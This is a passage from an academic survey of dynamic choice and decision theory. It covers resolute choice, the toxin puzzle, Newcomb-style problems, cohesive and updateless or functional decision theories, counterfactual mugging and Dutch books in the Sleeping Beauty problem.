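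That criticism does not apply to the person with the pies, the agent with Jaffray's urn or the buyer in the Opt-Out case, because what they want does not change. But they still have to explain why a comparison with what would have happened without a plan should matter once that outcome is no longer possible.

### Bratman's planners

Michael Bratman gives a more modest defence, based on what plans are for. People rely on plans to coordinate complicated projects, and a plan they reconsidered at every step would be useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised May 2025) attributes two requirements to Bratman. First, there is a general rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. Second, planners should consider how they will see the matter when the plan is complete and, other things being equal, should not change the plan in a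 way they will regret.

Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" illustrates the second requirement. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up one more. The highest settings are excruciating, and no amount of money would make up for living with them. If he planned to stop at setting 15 but moves on because he now prefers 16, he will move to 17 for the same reason and eventually end up in agony. Bratman's planner foresees that he would regret going on, so he stops at 15.

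Eve could use the same reasoning to stop after a hundred pieces of Satan's apple. Gustafsson objects to such stopping points when discussing a similar endless series of trades. If the agent picked the number arbitrarily at the start, it has no reason to care about that number on reaching it, and would rather go on for as many steps again. Bratman can answer that always acting on this preference leads to disaster. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think the agent does not even need a plan. Someone who is surfing the web instead of writing a memo can always surf for one more second without putting the memo at risk, but has to stop in time to finish it. In their view, a reasonable project permits a person to do less than the best thing at some moments, and rationality requires only that they do so often enough. Eve could then stop at any piece, whether or not she had planned to.

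Bratman has more recently moved away from the idea that planners should act against their current preferences. When a plan and a preference conflict, there may instead be rational pressure to change the preference.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka devised a case in 1983 that separates these defences. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You do not have to drink it to keep the money. Kavka rules out hypnotists and external incentives, so you cannot bind yourself.

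An irresolute agent knows that once it has the money it will have no reason to drink, so it cannot form the intention to drink and gets nothing. A resolute agent forms the intention, collects the million and drinks. Gauthier and McClennen accept this result and hold that an agent that did well to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people widely agree that the self-torturer should stop, but not that anyone should drink the toxin. Bratman's no-regret condition does not support drinking either, because someone who pours the toxin away has a million dollars and good health, and so has nothing to regret.

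The puzzle matters for Dutch books because their victims can end up in a similar position. By Tuesday, a ticket holder who refused to pay the dealer has already saved her dollar, just as the drinker already has the million, and keeping to the plan will now only make her worse off. But on Monday she wanted to keep the ticket for its own sake, whereas nobody ever wants to be ill for a day. One could therefore accept resolve when the planned act serves something the agent cared about, and reject it when only the intention was useful. By that standard, the person with the pies is closer to the drinker, since they never prefer keeping the apple pie to taking the cherry one.

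Critics of standard rational choice theory use such cases to argue that it is self-defeating, meaning that people who follow it satisfy their preferences less well than they would under some rival theory. Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, rejects the charge. Even if the charge were true of the toxin case, it would show only that being resolute is beneficial, and the robbery case has already shown that being irrational can be beneficial too.

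### Does only the future count?

Backward induction assumes that only what an agent can still reach matters, a premise decision theorists call separability. Resolute agents violate it. Jaffray's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, is an example. After heads, a resolute agent passes up the bet on red and takes the mixed offer of $2 plus a bet on black, because it would have bet on yellow after tails. Now suppose the mixed offer after tails is also on black, and avoiding the coin toss pays nothing. The best plan is then to bet on red whichever way the coin lands. After heads, the agent faces the same two bets in both versions, but it chooses differently because of what it would have been offered after tails.

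This looks strange, because the coin has landed and the other offer will never come. Jaffray treats it as something anyone who dislikes unknown odds must accept to avoid dominated plans. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) identifies conditions under which agents uncertain about the odds need not accept it. Committing to a plan at the start, working backwards, and choosing afresh at each point lead to the same choices for all possible payoffs only if the agent's beliefs meet two conditions. Roughly, the set of probabilities the agent takes seriously must include every combination of its views about early events with its views about later ones, and the set it forms afresh later must match the one its earlier beliefs imply. The urn breaks the first condition because if black is rare, yellow is common, so before the toss the agent cannot assume the worst about both black after heads and yellow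 after tails.

Gustafsson accepts separability and asks how a resolute agent would get itself to follow the plan. It might act against its preferences. The person with the pies would then keep the apple pie at the third offer while preferring the cherry pie, all things considered, which Gustafsson thinks is plainly irrational. A defender may reply, following Gauthier, that keeping the apple pie for free is better than what would have happened without the plan. That was a good reason to adopt the plan, but the choice at the third offer is between the apple pie and a cherry pie, and no longer involves paying 10 cents.

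A second answer is that making the plan changes what the agent prefers. Someone who has resolved to refuse every offer now likes apple pie best. Gustafsson replies that if people have to give up their cyclic preferences to escape exploitation, those preferences still seem irrational, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". On this answer, adopting the plan is also an act that the original problem did not include. One can then describe a case in which changing one's preferences is worse for the agent than paying the dealer's fee, so the agent will still pay. The same applies to plans that remove the agent's ability to depart from them, which amount to binding.

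The reply about changed preferences is strong against cyclic preferences, where the preferences themselves are supposed to be at fault, but weaker in the ticket holder's case. If resolving on Monday made her look forward to the concert on Tuesday, this would show that her tiredness was inconvenient, not that it was irrational.

The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans, or about not being exploited. Its last choice would then be between keeping the plan and having an apple pie, and breaking the plan and having a cherry pie, so it could keep the apple pie without going against its preferences. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about either for its own sake. The reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and the chance of a free apple pie is a sunk cost for anyone who can foresee that they will not keep it.

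In an example from the economist Mark Machina, what might have happened does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, and that giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. But if the history of a choice can make an outcome count as fair, it is not obvious why it cannot also make an outcome count as keeping a resolution. Gustafsson needs a limit on what people may rationally care about, and admits that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which imposes no such limits.

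A weaker kind of resolve requires agents to keep to a plan only when they do not prefer to depart from it. It would not save the person with the pies, but it can help when options are hard to compare. In John Broome's version of the biblical story, Abraham can obey God and sacrifice Isaac or disobey and save him, and the two options are neither equally good nor one better than the other. He sets out for the mountain, then turns back at its foot. Each choice seems permissible, but he has damaged his son's trust for nothing and would have done better to stay at home. Keeping to his plan would at least have avoided an outcome that was worse than another he could have had.

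Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in turning back. Abraham rejected the plan of going and then returning because staying at home would be better, but at the foot of the mountain he can no longer stay at home. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* takes the opposite approach and proposes a rule under which agents with such gaps in their preferences choose among whole plans, so that their preferences should never force them into a sure loss.

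### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* contains an argument against causal decision theorists who reject resolve. The usual case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem assumes that people should not choose an act if they know that a particular alternative would be better for them. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and that causal decision theory violates it for sequences.

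The example, Newcomb Insurance, is Schwarz's case of the $100 box and the later bet, but without the coin. The opaque box again contains the money only if a highly reliable predictor expected the agent to take just that box, and the odds on the bet are the same. The table gives the agent's total winnings.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
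| Take one, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

However many boxes the agent has taken, it trusts the predictor and will bet that the prediction was right. A foresighted agent takes this bet into account when choosing boxes. Under CDT, it should take one box if it is confident that the predictor expected it to take one, for $125 instead of $25, and both if it is confident that the predictor expected it to take both, for $25 instead of −$75.

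The agent therefore ends up in the first or the third row. In both columns, the first row pays $50 less than the fourth, and the third pays $50 less than the second. The agent has knowingly made a sequence of choices that is $50 worse than another, although this is not a Dutch book, because the agent may well make money. Ahmed concludes that the principle behind taking both boxes is "completely unmotivated".

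In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz answers that the principle for single acts rests on making the most of one's present situation. The later bet is outside the agent's present control, like another player's act. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought this about alone, so neither made a mistake. The first and fourth rows likewise differ in two choices, the boxes and the bet. At each step the agent can change only one of them, and changing one alone would leave the agent worse off.

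Schwarz admits it is odd that the agent's choices should depend on whether it makes them together or separately, since it wants the same thing at both steps and learns nothing important in between. But Schwarz thinks they do, because an agent that chooses a whole plan has a kind of control that an agent choosing one step at a time lacks.

McClennen would deny that agents have as little control over their own later acts as over a stranger's, but resolving to follow a plan does not help much here. If the predictor is never wrong, an agent that resolved to follow the second row would get $75, and one that resolved to follow the fourth would lose $25. An agent that follows the first row, taking one box and then betting that the prediction was right, gets $125. That sequence is the most profitable even though it is dominated. EDT also recommends it, and this raises no conflict for its defenders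 because they do not accept the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed's challenge is therefore about whether causalists can justify using dominance for single acts, and is not advice to avoid dominated sequences.

In the Opt-Out case with a Sunday prediction, resolve has the same drawback as a device that can bind the buyer to any plan. He avoids the seller's fee, but he keeps to the plan CDT recommends, which is to buy a box.

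### What resolve does to Dutch book arguments

If a resolute person can have cyclic preferences and still keep the pie without paying, the exploitation of other people with such preferences no longer shows that the preferences are at fault. It shows only that cyclic preferences are unsafe when combined with deciding afresh at each point, and we need some further reason to give up one rather than the other. This fits well with Rabinowicz's conditional advice that agents who decide piecemeal need safe beliefs and preferences.

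McClennen welcomes the possibility that rationality would permit more kinds of preference than expected utility theory allows. The publisher's summary of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* describes a conflict between several plausible conditions on choice over time, and says that once one weakens them to avoid the conflict, "the usual foundations of rational choice no longer prevail". Jaffray has a practical reason to welcome this too, since an adviser could respect a client's dislike of unknown odds and still protect the client from certain losses.

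Thoma reaches a similarly permissive conclusion by a different argument. On this view, serving one's more basic desires is what matters, and preferences between whole outcomes are only a rough guide to that. Someone with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation by ignoring a preference at the crucial moment or by changing it temporarily. Only people who want stable dispositions to choose have a reason to give up the cycle permanently. Gustafsson would count even a temporary change as support for the money-pump argument. This seems too quick, because someone who temporarily changes a preference to deal with a swindler has not admitted that it was a bad preference to have the rest of the time.

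Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend the main axioms of expected utility theory, and this defence fails if resolve is rational. That could be a further reason to reject resolve, but only for someone who has other grounds, such as Hedden's argument about reasons, for being sure that cyclic preferences are irrational. Someone with those grounds hardly needs the money pump. Defenders of Dutch book arguments also cannot easily dismiss McClennen's argument as merely practical, since their own arguments, like his, rely on the assumption that an avoidable loss is a sign that something is wrong.

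One-time Dutch books are unaffected, because the agent has no earlier plan to keep. The effect on the Dutch book for conditionalisation is harder to judge. Suppose the agent in the barometer example resolves on Monday to treat rain as 60% likely if the barometer falls. On Tuesday its credence drops to 0.4, but it refuses to sell the bet for $0.40. If its plan covers only this sale, the agent avoids the loss and keeps its strange way of revising beliefs. If the plan covers every decision that depends on the weather, including whether to take an umbrella, the agent acts exactly like someone who has conditionalised. Since credences are usually linked to betting prices, it is then unclear in what sense the agent's credence is still 0.4.

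## Rules that tell an agent to act as if it had been bound

An agent that follows a policy rule performs the act required by whichever policy was best, as judged from some earlier point, so it needs neither a binding device nor an earlier plan.

### Scoring whole strategies

Meacham's cohesive decision theory is an exact rule of this kind. A comprehensive strategy CS assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, and its cohesive expected utility is

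CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities, and the sum runs over every way w the world might be. ic(w : CS) is the probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows the strategy. An evidential version of the rule treats this as an ordinary conditional probability, while a causal version counts only what following the strategy would bring about. The agent performs whatever act the highest-scoring strategy assigns to its current problem.

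Take the evidential version and the two transparent boxes. Suppose a predictor that is right 99% of the time fills the second box if it expects the agent, on finding that box full, to leave the $1,000 behind. The two strategies that matter score as follows:

- Take only the second box if it is full, and both if it is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both boxes in either case: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

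An agent that can see the million therefore leaves the $1,000. It still uses what it sees, because the better strategy prescribes different acts for a full box and an empty one. The observation determines which part of the strategy applies but does not change how the agent scores strategies.

Taken literally, the formula also makes an adult serve whatever tastes it began life with. Parfit's Russian nobleman would have to spend his money at 60 on the causes of his youth, or perhaps of his infancy. Meacham offers a second formula that uses the agent's current utilities u:

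CoEU₂(CS) = Σ cr(ic) × Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

The agent uses its current credences cr only to average over its possible initial credences when it is unsure what those were.

The second formula still helps when beliefs change. If Monday's credences count as initial, the agent in the barometer example refuses to sell its bet for $0.40 on Tuesday, because by those credences the bet is worth $0.60 once the barometer has fallen. But the formula can do harm when tastes change. On Monday the concert-goer buys the $5 ticket because her best strategy is to buy it and keep it. By Tuesday her utilities have changed, and the formula doesn't stop her from selling the ticket for $3. She loses $2 for certain, which she would have avoided by foreseeing the sale and declining to buy.

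The rule scores each strategy as though the agent were sure to follow it. Meacham acknowledges the awkward result that an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should go there, even if she believes she will probably start drinking. The best strategy is to go and not drink, and her expected lapse does not count against it. By the first formula, Ulysses should likewise leave the rope on deck, since sailing past untied was worth 10 to him and sailing past tied up only 9. A policy rule can replace a binding device for an agent that reliably follows the rule, but an agent that doubts its own reliability still needs the device, even though the rule may tell it not to use one.

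### A policy version of causal decision theory

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a smaller change, which they call policy-CDT, with their own Dutch book in mind. Under it, the buyer does on Tuesday whatever he would have committed himself to on Monday. In the Opt-Out case he never pays to cancel the sale, because refusing to pay and buying nothing always leaves him $0.20 better off than paying, so he avoids the sure loss.

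Under policy-CDT, the buyer still buys a box, as he would if he had a device on Monday that could commit him to any plan, and he loses $0.25 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that when the seller offers the boxes with no chance to opt out, there is only one decision, so policy-CDT and ordinary CDT lead to the same choice. Policy-CDT therefore prevents the sure loss, but the buyer still makes the purchase that made opting out attractive.

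### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai proposed a more radical rule, updateless decision theory, in 2009. An updateless agent chooses as if it had not yet made its observations. This sounds like another way of saying that it chooses a policy, but the two ideas differ. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate them by drawing decision problems as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Besides the agent's decision D, each diagram has a node for its decision rule, written D̃, which determines how the agent would respond to each thing it might observe. With U for utility and Obs for what the agent has observed, the theories calculate different quantities:

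- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- Updateless CDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

The "do" means that we imagine setting the variable in the diagram directly, which changes its effects but not its causes. In updateless CDT, unlike in CDT, the agent sets its whole rule instead of one decision and leaves the observations out of the calculation.

MacDermott and colleagues stress that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have committed itself to acting. If it chose a whole rule but still took its observations into account, it would see the million in the transparent boxes and ask which rule does best given that the million is there. It would then choose a rule of taking both boxes.

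Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should choose how every instance of its decision procedure behaves. In the diagrams, FDT is updateless CDT with a different view of what an agent's rule can influence. For example, a program might play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Ordinarily, the two programs are modelled as merely sharing a source, so changing what one does leaves the other alone. Under FDT, the change is to what the code computes wherever it runs, so choosing to cooperate makes the copy cooperate too.

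| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless form of EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems and may be easier to apply. In principle, one could estimate what EDT needs by watching similar agents, and what updateless CDT needs by assigning decision rules to them at random. FDT requires knowing what would happen if a piece of code computed something other than what it does, and nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to find that out. MacDermott and colleagues consider this a serious gap in FDT and think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute.

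### Best from which starting point?

According to the table, updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Policy-CDT, however, takes both if the agent's first decision comes when it is already facing the boxes. The diagrams contain an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the prediction, so choosing a rule counts as influencing the prediction no matter how long ago the predictor made it. The same arrow would protect the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. A rule of buying a box would make the seller likely to leave that box empty, so the buyer would buy nothing. A causalist can object that the buyer cannot set on Tuesday the rule he had on Sunday. The arrow in effect places his choice before the prediction, and the theory needs some reason for choosing that time.

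Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the agent's choice depends on when its first decision comes. On Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, with at most a faint suspicion of what is coming. On Friday a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's boxes, which the predictor has filled on the basis of the scan. Suppose policy-CDT starts just before the first decision in the problem, which is on Thursday, when a policy of taking one box could still affect the scan. If the agent thinks the scan and the boxes have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and the predictor has the usual 99% accuracy, that policy adds $990 to its expected winnings and a policy of taking both adds $11, so on Saturday it takes one box. Without the peppermint, its first decision comes after the scan, and it takes both boxes under the same rule.

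No sensible theory should make what an agent ought to do depend on whether it ate a peppermint. This dependence on the past is worse than a resolute agent's. Resolute agents violate separability, the principle that only what an agent can still reach matters, but they do so to carry out a plan they adopted. The peppermint eater had no plan, and its choice on Thursday affected nothing.

One could avoid this by always starting from the agent's first credences. The peppermint would then make no difference, and a causal agent would take one box whenever the predictor examined it after it first had those credences. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the prediction rests on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing from every later starting point. Starting from first credences also doesn't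 help an evidential agent that is born knowing what is in both boxes.

Meacham considers first credences an arbitrary choice and prefers ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Dennis Whitcomb suggested a variant, the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Ur-priors don't depend on the agent's history, so an evidential agent born knowing the contents of the boxes would still leave the $1,000. Its knowledge counts as evidence, which the rule sets aside.

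Ur-priors are much harder to identify than first credences, which someone actually held. Nobody has ever held an ur-prior, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one correct set for everybody. Ur-priors also give weight to every predictor that might have existed, including demons like the one in Newcomb's Revenge, which reward the opposite disposition. An agent on Thursday can dismiss these demons as far-fetched because of what it knows about the world. Without evidence, it would need another reason to think them less likely.

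In the other case that Oesterheld and Conitzer raise, the buyer's wife answers Monday's offer to cancel the sale instead of the buyer. The couple share a bank account and have the same beliefs, and both follow policy-CDT. His first decision comes on Tuesday, so he will buy a box. She foresees this but cannot choose his policy, so she pays $0.20 to cancel rather than accept an average loss of $0.25. The couple loses the $0.20 that policy-CDT was supposed to save, although the offers and amounts are unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear to them how policy-CDT should deal with this.

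Meacham sketches a rule that could deal with the couple's case, "global" cohesive decision theory, which scores assignments of a strategy to every possible agent and has each agent carry out its own part. Refusing to pay and buying nothing would then be one joint option for the couple, and it beats paying. This works because they want the same thing. Two strangers in a prisoner's dilemma who each applied the rule by their own utilities would both defect, because each prefers the assignment in which they defect and the other cooperates. The rule also requires a single set of ur-priors for everyone. That is a lot to assume, but without something like it, a policy rule protects against such losses only when one person makes all the decisions.

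### Paying after a lost coin toss

The consistency of updateless agents has a drawback, which is clearest in a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin, tells you that it landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You had never heard of this arrangement before the toss, and you will never meet the predictor again.

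With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 before the toss. Both CDT and EDT would recommend binding yourself to that policy if you could do so in time to affect the prediction. After the coin lands tails, both recommend keeping the $100, whereas an updateless agent pays.

The case for paying is the same as the case for binding. An agent that always does what it would have committed itself to doing gets every benefit that commitment could have brought, without needing advance warning. If many people met such predictors, those who pay would gain an average of $4,950 per meeting. Someone who approves of binding oneself before the toss, but not of paying after it, seems to accept that the policy is good and object only to carrying it out.

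The case against paying the $100 is that it benefits only the predictor, since the coin has landed and the $10,000 will never arrive. Paying is harder to accept than leaving $1,000 in a transparent box. In the box case, the agent can see a million dollars that it would probably not have had without its disposition, whereas after tails the disposition has brought it only a request for money. Gauthier's test for a resolution is whether carrying it out leaves the agent better off than never having made it, which supports leaving the $1,000 but not paying the $100. A resolute agent in McClennen's sense need not pay either, because it had no plan.

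Several people have raised a general version of this complaint with Meacham, asking why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences instead of its current ones. Meacham replies that this depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means maximising expected utility as standard theory understands it, the objectors are assuming that cohesive decision theory is wrong. If it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by its current credences. Meacham thinks the rule is justified because it gives intuitively correct advice.

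The reply shows that the complaint is not neutral, but it also makes the rule depend entirely on intuitions about cases. Those intuitions support the rule when it keeps Eve in Eden, though they are at best divided when it requires an agent to hand $100 to a predictor for the sake of a prize she already knows she has missed.

The two sides may be answering different questions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a post about the rules developed on the online forum LessWrong, argues that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". If updateless rules are about what it is best to be committed to, and standard theories are about what it is best to do now, both could be correct about the mugging. This reading reconciles the two sides but puts updateless theories at some disadvantage, since the person the predictor asks for $100 made no commitment and wants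 to know what to do now.

### Memory loss

Binding oneself and resolving both rely on a later self that is held to an earlier self's decision or remembers it. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the later self loses some of that memory. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. She knows all this but cannot tell the awakenings apart. "Halfers" say that her credence in heads should still be ½ when she wakes, because she always knew she would wake up. "Thirders" say it should be ⅓, because over many repetitions only a third of awakenings would follow heads.

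Christopher Hitchcock used a diachronic Dutch book to argue against halfers in 2004. A simple version needs two kinds of bet:

- On Sunday, Beauty wins $15 if the coin lands tails and loses $15 if it lands heads.
- At each awakening, she wins $10 if the coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails.

A halfer who follows CDT finds each bet fair at the time, but she ends up $5 poorer however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10, and if it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. The bookmaker can sleep and forget along with her, so he need not know anything she doesn't.

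Sleeping Beauty can avoid the loss by choosing a policy on Sunday. She can see then that accepting the bet whenever she wakes would win $10 after heads and lose $20 after tails, an average of −$5, so she will choose to refuse it. She does not have to decide whether her credence on waking should be ½ or ⅓. A thirder would refuse the waking bet anyway, and so would a halfer who follows evidential decision theory, since she treats accepting it now as evidence that she accepts it at any other awakening. Armstrong (2017) notes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that evidential halfers and causal thirders generally make the same decisions, which makes it hard to infer the right credence from the right bets.

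Armstrong's theory for such cases, which he presents as a version of updateless and functional decision theory, assumes that an agent can commit its future selves as long as they remember the commitment and share its preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can bind her Monday and Tuesday selves, but on Monday she cannot bind her Tuesday self. Armstrong calls this assumption about commitment the missing piece in the Dutch book arguments about Beauty, because it makes the selves who accept the various bets act as one person. The arguments also need an assumption about how much these selves care for one another. If Tuesday's self is indifferent to what Monday's self lost, the two losses of $10 do not add up to a loss of $20 for anyone.

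Deciding anew at each awakening can cost Beauty money even when nobody disputes her credences. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) describes a game with no coin, in which she wakes three times, remembers no earlier awakening, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she does the same thing at both of the other awakenings. Pressing Right now then raises her payment from $200 to $300 if she presses Left at the other two, and from nothing to $100 if she presses Right at them. CDT therefore recommends Right each time, and she leaves with $100, although a policy of always pressing Left would have earned her $200.

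The awakenings interact in this game because the value of one press depends on the others. Conitzer proves that a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her expected payment, as judged beforehand, when there is no such interaction, meaning that each act adds its own amount to the total and does not affect later awakenings. She therefore does not need a policy rule in those games, though a halfer sometimes fails to maximise her expected payment.

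If Beauty can randomise, she has a policy she can stick to under CDT even in the game with three awakenings. Her best policy is then to press Right with a probability of about 0.146, independently each time, which earns $220.71 on average. If she expects to follow it, the other two presses are both Left with probability 0.729, one of each with probability 0.25, and both Right with probability 0.021. Pressing Left now is worth 0.729 × $200 + 0.25 × $300, and pressing Right is worth 0.729 × $300 + 0.021 × $100. Both come to about $221, so she has no reason to deviate. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when the only complication is that an agent faces indistinguishable copies of one decision, the policy that is best beforehand is always one that a causal thirder can stick to.

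Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same holds when predictors are involved. They start by supposing, as Neal does, that an agent facing the boxes might itself be the predictor's simulation. If the agent gives this a probability of ½, taking one box has a ½ chance of causing the predictor to add $1,000,000 and a ½ chance of costing the agent $1,000. CDT then favours one box by $499,500. Cooper and colleagues extend the idea to predictors and lookalikes that run no simulations by having the agent assign some credence to being any part of the world whose behaviour depends on its policy. The agent assigns more credence where the dependence is stronger.

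They prove that if the dependence is differentiable, a causal decision theorist with these beliefs can stick to a policy exactly when the derivative of its expected utility, assessed at the outset, is not positive in the direction of any act. The best policy always meets this condition, so causal decision theory with suitable beliefs permits it without any binding or updateless rule.

Permitting a policy is weaker than recommending it, since bad policies can meet the condition too. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, twins play a prisoner's dilemma, and one of them forgets her first decision and has to decide again. The other twin can stick to her best policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, but she can also stick to always defecting, or to her worst policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36. The results also require that the agent can randomise, so they do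 not help the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, who cannot. Cooper and colleagues say that their version of CDT works poorly without randomisation.

The beliefs themselves are also a drawback. In counterfactual mugging, a causal decision theorist of this kind would pay the $100 because it would think it might be the predictor's simulation, in which case the real coin landed heads and paying brings in $10,000. With equal credence in the two possibilities, paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did before the toss. The agent is no longer paying for a prize it knows it has missed, but only because it doubts that the coin landed tails, even if the predictor has just shown it the coin.
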